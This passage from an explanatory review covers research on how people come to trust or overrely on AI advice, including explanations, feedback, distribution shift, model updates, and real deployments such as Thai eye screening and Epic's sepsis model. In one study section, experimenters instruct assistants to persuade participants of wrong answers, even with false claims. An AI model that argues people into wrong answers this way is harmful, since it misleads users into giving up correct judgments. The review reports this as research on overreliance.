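| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people without AI on questions where the advice was wrong.

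The overall score hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised the total by almost five points. It rose by one, which means that people did about five points worse when the advice was right. If the AI is right in a proportion $a$ of cases and people keep the same habits, forcing functions change accuracy by roughly

$$19(1-a) - 5a = 19 - 24a \text{ points}$$

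They would therefore help more if the AI got worse. With an AI that was right only half the time, the gain would be seven points. Explanations that only make people more willing to follow advice would help less as the AI got worse.

The experiment can't show that answering first caused the improvement, because these figures pool the three forcing functions, and there were no significant differences between them. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, but they also trusted the AI less and liked the system less with forcing functions. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's mistakes best in the versions they trusted and liked least.

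The AI's mistakes were also fairly easy to spot. It overlooked ingredients, and users could compare the meal with a list of what it had recognised. Thinking harder may help a dermatologist less if the only explanation is a heat map.

### Making checking cheaper than the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well ignore it. On this account, they are more likely to use explanations when the task is hard and checking is easy.

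The researchers tested this by having 731 people solve mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. It explained each choice by highlighting a path to that exit, and when the choice was wrong, the path went through a wall. Each person practised with feedback and then solved mazes without feedback.

In the main experiment, 340 people saw the AI's answer either with or without the path. Showing the path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in small ones of 10 by 10. The estimated reductions were 0.16 for small mazes, 0.92 for medium ones and 1.74 for large ones, on the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no effect. Only the reduction for large mazes was clearly different from 0.

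Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" described the same route, but people who received them followed wrong answers as often as people who received no explanation. Tracing such a list through a maze is tedious. The form of the explanation mattered here, even though its content was accurate.

In an exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never followed a wrong answer. But if software can detect that its path crosses a wall, its developers could have it look for another route instead of showing the wrong one. The result mainly shows that people don't follow advice when they can plainly see that it's mistaken.

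Money had an effect too. People relied less on wrong answers when each solved maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A simple rule captures the trade-off. If advice is wrong with probability $p$, acting on wrong advice costs $L$, and checking costs $c$ in time and effort, checking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

If an AI is wrong on 20% of mazes, checking is worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one, assuming that anyone who checks ends up with the right exit. If the AI is wrong on only 1% of mazes, checking is worth half a cent even at the higher rate, so a sensible user may stop checking. That user is then unlikely to notice if conditions change and the AI gets worse.

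In the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, participants gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These participants valued explanations more when they made checking easier. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues' participants liked explanations that did not improve their accuracy.

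Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can recognise a wall, and the researchers made sure that every path matched the AI's answer exactly. A heat map of a mole does not make the diagnosis much easier to check, because the dermatologist still has to examine the mole and judge for herself.

### Whether the explanation lets users verify the answer

Computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) conclude more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a well-known class of mathematical problems whose solutions are very hard to find but quick to check.

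Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let the reader verify an AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace in a trusted encyclopaedia. The reader can verify the answer at once. If the AI instead classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reviewer may still have hated the film, so the reader has to check the whole review.

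Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone:

| Explanation allows verification | Team did better than either alone | Team did better, but also without explanations | Team did not do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern is perfect, which is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification when the results of the studies were already available. There are also only five successes, and one of them is the maze study. But their account explains why bar charts and heat maps have done so badly across many different tasks.

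It also suggests how an explanation could protect users when a model changes. Suppose a user can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone if it isn't. If the AI is right in a proportion $a$ of cases and the user is right in a proportion $h$ of the rest, their joint accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right on 80% of cases would still reach 82% with its help. If a more realistic AI dropped from 90% to 70% accuracy after a change of equipment, the same person's accuracy with its help would fall from 98% to 94%, but it could never fall below 80%.

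Few real explanations come close to this. Many can cast doubt on an answer but can't confirm it. For example, a highlighted mark outside the lung on a chest scan suggests a problem with a cancer diagnosis, but a highlight inside the lung doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld also point out that an AI can be right for a wrong reason. A user who notices the bad reason still has to solve the case themselves, and may reject a correct answer.

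Some answers cannot be verified when they are given, whatever explanation comes with them. For example, nobody can confirm today that a borrower will default next year. A diagnosis of melanoma can be partly checked. If a system showed a dermatologist last year's photograph of a mole beside this year's and pointed out that the mole had doubled in width, she could confirm the growth with a ruler, which would support the diagnosis without proving it.

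On this view, an explanation does not have to be faithful. If a language model guesses an answer and then produces a valid proof, the reader can accept the proof however the model arrived at the answer. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people judge how well a model will generalise, which is what the students did when they saw that the classifier used snow. Trustability concerns both, since a user wants to know whether today's answer is right and whether the model will still work next year. An explanation that is very good for judging one could be useless for judging the other.

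### Evidence and sources from language models

Language models can cite evidence that readers can look up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a study in which people thought aloud while using a language model, to find out which features of its responses affected their reliance on it. The features that stood out were explanations, inconsistencies within explanations, and sources.

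In experiments, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could also reduce reliance on wrong answers.

These results fit the idea of checkability. A source lets readers compare the answer with something outside the model, and readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. Both checks can fail, because a source may be wrong and a model may make a mistake without contradicting itself.

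*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. For some questions, a human team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the two AI agents' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

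Players switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. In one match, one AI agent agreed with the players' guess and reported 95% confidence, while a second gave a different answer with 80% confidence but cited the text of the question. The players preferred the citation to the higher confidence and correctly switched to the second agent's answer.

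Gor and colleagues say their observational design cannot establish causes. For instance, an AI may cite clues more often on questions that are easy for it. When teams revised an answer, they said they relied on agreement between the two AI agents in 54.8% of cases, on their own knowledge in 35.0% and on an explanation in only 4.4%.

Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors of whether an AI was right, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used words similar to those in the question. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the strongest predictors of both correctness and players' choices. A developer could therefore make wrong answers more persuasive by adding quotations that don't bear on the answer.

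Agreement could also mislead the teams. When a team's first answer was wrong, and one AI agent agreed with it while the other had the right answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A dermatologist might make the same mistake if a classifier's output matched her wrong diagnosis and a colleague disagreed.

The teams learned to pick the right AI agent when the agents disagreed and one was right, doing so 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They could watch the agents win and lose points throughout the tournament, and they had good reason to care. The study doesn't separate the effect of this feedback from that of the explanations.

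### Telling users about a model's limits

Developers could also tell users about a model's weaknesses before they start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the study in which British adults judged a skin-lesion classifier, was mainly an experiment on this idea. Participants saw each of their 15 images with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled the classifier's training data. The researchers divided them at random among five introductions:

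- no example predictions;
- two predictions in which the classifier was confident;
- two in which it was unconfident;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

The last introduction is close to a lesson in distribution shift. The researchers expected it to calibrate trust best. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six metrics of the classifier's performance.

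The demonstration was the only introduction that affected how people calibrated their trust, and its effect depended on the measure. People who had seen it differed from people who had seen no examples on three of the six measures for trust in individual predictions, and on four of the six for estimates of accuracy. After controlling for other differences between people, the researchers found no effect on the Trust in AI Scale, which measures trust in the system as a whole.

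People who saw the demonstration rated their trust in individual predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 among people who had seen no examples. A higher average can be closer to a classifier's accuracy without anyone being better at spotting its errors. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, a person who rates every prediction 73 is closer to its accuracy than a person who rates every prediction 67, but neither can tell a good prediction from a bad one.

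The demonstration itself also may not have caused the difference. People who received only one confident and one unconfident example did not differ significantly in their trust from people who also received the demonstration. The full introduction may have worked simply because it contained more information.

The researchers also expected calibration to improve as people worked through the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. This finding is limited because they could not reliably fit the statistical models needed to track calibration over time. Participants also did not find out which lesions were melanomas, so they had far less to learn from than the quiz players. A dermatologist who receives laboratory results might do better.

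The set of images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions was calibrated, compared with about 3% for the introductions. The researchers infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were. But part of the 31% may be arithmetic. If everyone rated every prediction 70, people whose set had an accuracy of 70% would seem far better calibrated than people whose set had an accuracy of 50%, even if nobody had noticed how accurate the predictions were. The sets explained far less of the variation in the ratings themselves, and that smaller share is a better guide to how much people noticed.

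### When the model is better than its user

Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems, where a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise it, though they need not have been able to find it themselves. Checkable explanations can therefore help people use models that outperform them, but only if those people know enough to verify the answers.

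Suppose an expert in theoretical physics uses a model that makes fewer mistakes than she does. She checks its answers against her own and rejects any that differ. Some of the answers she rejects will be right, because the error is in her own calculation.

If she is right on 90% of the problems and the model on 98%, and they make their mistakes independently, then in 1,000 problems the model would be right and she would be wrong on 98, and the reverse would happen on 18. When they disagreed and one of them was right, the model would be right about 84% of the time, so disagreeing with it would be a reason for her to check her own work.

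This example shows that an expert's first judgment is a poor substitute for verification, but it does not refute Fok and Weld. Finding an error is often harder than recognising it once someone points it out, and an explanation that identified the exact step where the two solutions diverged would give the expert something to check. Experiments that score reliance against an answer key also need to verify the key, because if it is wrong, a person who sensibly follows the model counts as over-reliant.

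Some users cannot follow the step at all. One person interviewed in Vancouver admitted to lacking the medical knowledge to assess the reasons for a diabetes prediction, and a more detailed explanation would not have changed that. For such users, Fok and Weld recommend judging reliance by whether it was a good strategy, not by how the case turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and that choice is still right if the AI makes a rare mistake.

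This is sound advice for anyone who knows the AI's current accuracy. But the 99.999% figure comes from past cases, and the advice is meant for users who cannot check new answers. If changed conditions cut the AI's accuracy to 50%, these users would do better to ignore the AI, but they could not tell from its explanations that its accuracy had fallen.

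## Experiments in which the model or its inputs change

In most of the experiments described so far, the model and the kind of cases it received stayed the same. A smaller number of experiments deliberately change the model or its inputs. Some give a model inputs unlike its training data. Others make a system unreliable partway through the experiment, or ask people to compare a model with an updated version that may be worse.

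### Unfamiliar inputs

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple linear models on part of a population and tested them on the rest. In two of their tasks, crowd workers predicted whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed which of five professions a short biography described. The models had learned only from defendants over about 25 and from biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were unfamiliar to them. Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases each. Working alone, the models and the people were right this often:

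| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In both tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on the unfamiliar cases. In the task about release, they also agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised the model was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants.

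The experiment gives only weak evidence that trust fell when the model got worse. One group never saw the model's predictions, yet its answers also matched them less often on the unfamiliar cases. These people may have judged young defendants differently from a model that had never been trained on any.

The study gives better evidence that people relied on the model where they shouldn't have. On unfamiliar cases in the tasks about release and professions, people who saw the model's predictions while deciding generally gave the same wrong answers as the model more often than people who did not see them.

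Some participants had interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Compared with fixed highlights, these explanations did not improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, though participants found them more useful in the tasks about defendants. In the reoffending task, participants with interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced them. The tool gave predictions for 22-year-olds just as it did for 40-year-olds, so experimenting with it would not have revealed that the model had not been trained on any 22-year-olds.

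*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a more worrying result from Chiang and Yin (2021), whose participants relied on a model more on unfamiliar inputs, where it performed worse. This could happen if unfamiliar cases are also harder for people. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 80% of ordinary lesions and 65% of unusual ones, and believes her classifier is right on 90% of both. She would think it 10 points better than herself on ordinary lesions and 25 points better on unusual ones, so she has more reason to follow it on the unusual ones. If it is really right on only 70% of those, its advantage there is 5 points.

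The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the drop in agreement that Liu and colleagues found may not have been a drop in reliance.

### Telling users when an input is unfamiliar

Developers could measure how familiar an input is to a model and show users the result. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on three health models, including a skin-lesion classifier. The classifier was right on 92% of images from the collection it was trained on and 74% of images from another collection. It classified every photograph of a face it was given as a vascular lesion.

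One of their methods uses the network's internal representation of an image, $f(x)$, which is a long list of numbers. For each diagnosis $c$, the training images have an average representation $\mu_c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely they spread around it. The method measures how far a new image is from the nearest average, allowing for that spread:

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

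A large distance means the image doesn't resemble those of any diagnosis the model has learned. Park and colleagues converted such measurements into a score from 0 to 100, on which 95% of familiar inputs score at least 90. Their "confidence score" differs from the softmax score shown to a dermatologist, which can be high even for a picture of a face.

They then showed 192 crowd workers 24 imagined test results, based on photographs, lung sounds or movement data, with and without the score. People trusted results with high scores more and results with low scores less. The scores had a smaller effect on whether people would make a medical decision based on the result. Nobody's health was at stake. The scores also always fitted the inputs, so people may partly have been reacting to how strange an input looked. The researchers acknowledge that randomly assigning scores would separate the two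 effects.

The scores detect gross mistakes in the input much better than small changes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the distance method rejected all the photographs of faces but only 10% of the lesion images from the other collection. A second method rejected 95% of the faces and 26% of those lesion images. On this scale, between 74% and 90% of those lesion images would have scored 90 or more, depending on the method, even though the classifier was 18 points less accurate on that collection.

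A dermatologist can see for herself that a face is not a mole. She needs help with differences she can't see, such as those between two cameras, but many of those images would get a high score, which would reassure her without good reason.

### A few confident errors

The experiments on unfamiliar inputs mixed good and bad conditions. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, instead made a system fail for a while and then recover. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and immediately learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

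The system was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. After ten normal questions, some participants saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with confidence between 70% and 100%. The remaining 45 questions were normal again.

The errors lowered people's average bet by an estimated 1.4 cents, and trust stayed low afterward. In a comparison of different numbers of errors, people who had seen five still bet less in the last 20 questions than people who had seen none, averaging 5.3 cents compared with 6.8, and they earned less as a result. By then they could again judge the answers almost as well as the others, getting 90% right compared with 92%. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect. Five right answers with very low confidence also lowered trust, but by less than five confident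 errors did.

The average session took less than seven minutes, although researchers often call this effect lasting. The system was also unusually easy to interpret at first, because every answer with confidence above 55% was right until the errors began. Users of a real classifier, who have already seen some confident mistakes, might react less strongly to five more.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, so more than half of the drop carried over to the subject without confident errors. Whether people should lose trust in both subjects depends on the cause of the errors. If a classifier fails on the soles of the feet because its training data included few images of them, a dermatologist has little reason to trust it less on backs, but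 if it fails because the new camera distorts colours, she should trust it less everywhere.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Those participants learned the outcome of every bet. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined what happens when people don't. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, with two possible answers each. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted its answer to the fifth question:

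| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
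| 4. AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They relied less on an assistant that had always been wrong, but most of them still followed it. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

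In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and they now followed an assistant that had given four wrong answers as often as one that had given four right answers. They had some sense that the consistently wrong assistant was unreliable. When asked afterwards how often the assistant had been wrong, they rated it 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the consistently right one. During the first four questions, they had also resisted about half of its wrong arguments when they disagreed with it, but resisting one argument did not make them warier of the next.

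The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants could have differed in other ways. The third therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also used a harder test, because the students had already answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so following it meant giving up a right one. With feedback, the assistant's record again made a large difference. Without feedback, the difference was small, favoured the assistant that had always been wrong, and could easily be due to chance.

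The 67% figure in this experiment bears most directly on trustability. These students had checked the assistant four times and found it right every time. When it then gave a wrong answer, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of, compared with only 38% of students who had the same assistant but no feedback. Feedback had given students good reason to trust the assistant, and that trust made them more likely to accept its wrong answer when it changed.

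The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and all 263 people who received advice also received feedback. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors. Yet people adopted the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see errors, instead of starting low and growing.

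Users were less likely to give up a right answer when they were confident in it. Across the experiments, the researchers estimate that an AI assistant would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer to give it up, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference when people's own answers were wrong. If a classifier has got worse, an experienced dermatologist may therefore resist its mistakes on the kinds of mole she knows well, but not on the puzzling ones, where she most wants its help.

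The assistants had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, even with false claims, whereas a melanoma classifier has no such instructions. The one-line hints only named an answer, so they are closer to a classifier's output. People followed the hints much less, but the pattern was similar. A bad record reduced reliance when there was feedback but made almost no difference without it.

### Judging an update

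Developers change most systems on purpose, and users may have to decide whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 people and a simple computer game in which an agent collects coloured balls on a board and avoids lava. The agent follows a policy, a rule that determines its move in every situation. In each of five rounds, participants corrected some of the agent's moves, and the software used the corrections to choose a new policy. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

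Among participants who received every update automatically, about a third of the updates lowered the policy's average score over 18 boards. Participants who saw the old and updated policies on the board they had just corrected rejected only 42.0% of the harmful updates. Those who saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most rejected 72.7%.

People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, though they thought the board they had corrected showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. It did, but it revealed little about how the agent would do elsewhere.

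The software had to score both policies on many boards to find the most revealing one. A developer who has those scores could reject a bad update without asking anyone. The method would be more useful if software could find the differences and let people judge which version is better. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of a classifier on 1,000 old images of lesions with known diagnoses. The old version is right on 900 and the new one on 850. Only the old version is right on 80 of the images, and only the new one is right on 30. A dermatologist who looked at those 110 would soon see which version was better, at least for images from the old camera.

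Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other work in which simply telling users about an update helped restore trust after a failure. They give no figures for either result. If the second result holds generally, telling users that a classifier has been "improved" could restore their trust even if the update fixed nothing.

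### Why a silent change leaves trust where it was

These results suggest that users learn about a model mainly from outcomes they can see. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people with an ideal learner who follows a standard formula. If the learner begins by believing that a model is right in a proportion $p$ of cases, and then sees $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the new belief is

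$$\frac{Sp + c}{S + c + f}$$

$S$ is the weight of the initial belief, expressed as a number of cases. Without feedback, $c$ and $f$ are both zero, so even an ideal learner's belief stays at $p$, no matter how much worse the model has become.

The formula also shows why feedback may work slowly. Suppose a dermatologist has seen 200 laboratory results, and her classifier was right on 90% of them. A new camera then cuts the classifier's accuracy to 60%, and the classifier is right on 12 of the next 20 lesions. Her new estimate is $(180 + 12)/220$, or 87%. A colleague who starts from the same 90% but gives it the weight of only 10 cases arrives at $(9 + 12)/30$, or 70%, which is much closer to the true 60%. The first dermatologist's estimate is too high because the formula treats the classifier's accuracy as constant and so weights each old result as much as each new one. If she knew the new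 camera might affect the classifier, she could start a new count.

Doctors also learn the true diagnosis only for the lesions they remove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and doctors remove only the lesions that the classifier flags. The classifier flags 190 harmless lesions with either camera, but it flags 48 melanomas with the old camera and only 35 with the new one. Missed melanomas rise from 2 to 15, but the dermatologist doesn't see them because those patients have gone home. The dermatologist sees only that melanomas have fallen from 20% to 16% of removed lesions, which could easily happen by chance.

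People can sometimes learn without feedback. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, discussed by Jones and colleagues, people estimated the dates of historical events with the help of advisors. They could tell good advisors from bad ones without learning the right dates, perhaps because some guesses were obviously far off. People get no such clue from an answer of "melanoma" or "benign", and a persuasive argument may keep them from noticing one. This may be why the British adults who judged a skin-lesion classifier without learning the diagnoses showed no sign of improving over 15 images.

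### Feedback, warnings and explanations as remedies

Feedback has the best experimental support of the three, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random and found that whether a bad record mattered depended on it. But people often don't use it. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases.

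When people did change their estimates, they changed them by about as much as the ideal learner would have. They were also more likely to change them when the outcome was more surprising. People who never changed their estimates finished about 30 percentage points away from the AI's real accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for the others. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, so the 67.3% probably overstates how often people learned nothing.

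How well a warning works depends heavily on how specific it is. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tracks a user's trust and the machine's trustworthiness during a conversation. It estimates trust from the user's ratings and from whether the user accepts each answer. The software computes the machine's trustworthiness score from good and bad events recorded by an observer. When trust exceeds this score by more than a small margin, the chatbot displays the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

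An observer secretly introduced flaws while participants worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks. Estimated trust did not change after 16 of 25 of these flaws, although the screen showed the machine's score. When trust was too high, a warning alone did not change it in 21 of 26 steps.

The trial had only 15 participants, five for each type of task, and 144 recorded steps. The researchers chose many of the numbers in their formulas by judgment, and they present the trial as a demonstration of the system rather than a test of causes. Its results are therefore only suggestive, but they fit those of Jones and colleagues. Jones and colleagues told participants in their first two experiments that the advisor might not always be correct, but in the second, nearly nine in ten still followed an assistant that had always been wrong. In the earlier experiments on apartment prices, however, a message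 that pointed out the unusual apartments did help people. Users can act on a warning about a particular case more easily than on one that applies equally to every answer.

Explanations did worst in these experiments, and some increased overreliance. In Ding and colleagues' trial, explanations that added information without correcting anything were followed by higher trust in 7 of 10 cases, though the machine's score had not improved. Jones and colleagues' third experiment offers a stronger comparison. Without feedback, 48% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation with an assistant that had always been wrong, compared with 16% after a one-line hint from a source that had also always been wrong. The assistant's arguments made its wrong answers much more persuasive. The side-by-side demonstrations in Solomon and colleagues' game worked better, probably because people could see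 the results of a change instead of reading reasons for an answer.

Corrections seemed to work best in Ding and colleagues' trial, where they narrowed the gap between trust and the machine's score all six times that trust was too high. But the software counted every correction in the machine's favour, so the machine's score was bound to rise. Correcting a model is still a sensible response to excessive trust, as long as somebody has noticed the fault.

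Users can also decide in advance where to rely on a model. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, 240 crowd workers tried out a model that detects abusive comments and chose keywords for which its judgments seemed reliable. The model would then act only on comments containing those words. This made its decisions more precise, both on the kind of comments it was trained on and on an unfamiliar kind. On the unfamiliar kind, however, the model and keywords together still did worse than flagging every comment that contained one of the words.

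Errors reduced trust more quickly in some experiments than in others. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, five errors lowered bets for the rest of the session, whereas most of Jones and colleagues' first group followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times. The tasks may explain the difference. People who bet on a system's answers lose money whenever they trust it wrongly, and they can judge it only by its confidence and its record. Jones and colleagues' students also had the assistant's arguments, and they had little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question. In the third experiment, where students were sure of their answer, only 21% followed an assistant with the same bad record.

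No experiment described here gave some users explanations and others feedback while the same model deteriorated, so the two remedies can only be compared indirectly. However, Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daehwan Ahn and others as evidence that learning the outcomes of a model's predictions can affect trust more than being able to understand the model.

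## Trust in deployed systems and in opinion surveys

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people became warier of a bad assistant only if they learned how its answers had turned out. Outside experiments, whether users get this feedback depends on where they work. Weather forecasters find out within days where a storm went, but a hospital may use a prediction model for years without checking it against its own patients.

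### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, which can lead to blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tried a deep learning system there to detect this damage, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. In the laboratory, it had detected more than 90% of diseased cases and cleared more than 90% of healthy ones.

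In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in 11 clinics used a deep learning system for eye screening. Over eight months, they watched screenings and interviewed the nurses.

The main problem was that the system often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) recounts that the system rejected 21% of the images, although human readers found them acceptable. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in such an image, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it.

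Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software ran on remote computers. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure can leave out the images that a system rejects. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 images, and the system rejects 210 of them and is right on 95% of the rest. It gives about 750 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A tester who ignores the rejected images will report an accuracy of 95%, but the clinic gets a right answer for only about 75% of its images.

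Rejecting poor images is still a sensible precaution. Beede (2020) points out in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blurs and dark patches can hide the features that a diagnosis depends on. A lower threshold would have produced more answers, but some of the extra ones might have been wrong, and the nurses would have had no warning. Google instead changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records, and clinics no longer referred every such patient automatically. This made the system less of a burden without changing the model.

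The nurses also hoped for benefits that had little to do with their own trust in the system. Some wanted to learn from it to judge images better. Others wanted to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," said one. Convincing the doctors depended more on the doctors' trust in the system than on the nurses'.

Google's model seems to have performed well in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 Thai patients, with specialists rechecking every image for safety. But *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review in Retinal Physician, reports that between 8% and 39% of images were rejected. If that range reflects differences between clinics, nurses could have had good reason to rely on the system in one clinic but not in another, even though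 its diagnoses were equally accurate in both.

Beede and colleagues did not compare these clinics with similar ones that lacked the system, so they could not tell how much of the nurses' frustration came from the system and how much from overcrowding. They did find practical problems that laboratory tests had missed. Google has continued the work in Thailand, and in February 2025 it announced a plan with the company Perceptra to screen about a million people there over ten years, according to Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

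### The Epic sepsis model

The Thai nurses could tell that the system had failed when they got no result, but doctors had no such sign when a model for predicting sepsis failed. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum like the simple model of apartment prices. Although the model does not use deep learning, the hospitals faced the same question as buyers of a deep network, whether the developer's figures would hold for their own patients.

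*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of patients scores 1. The model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

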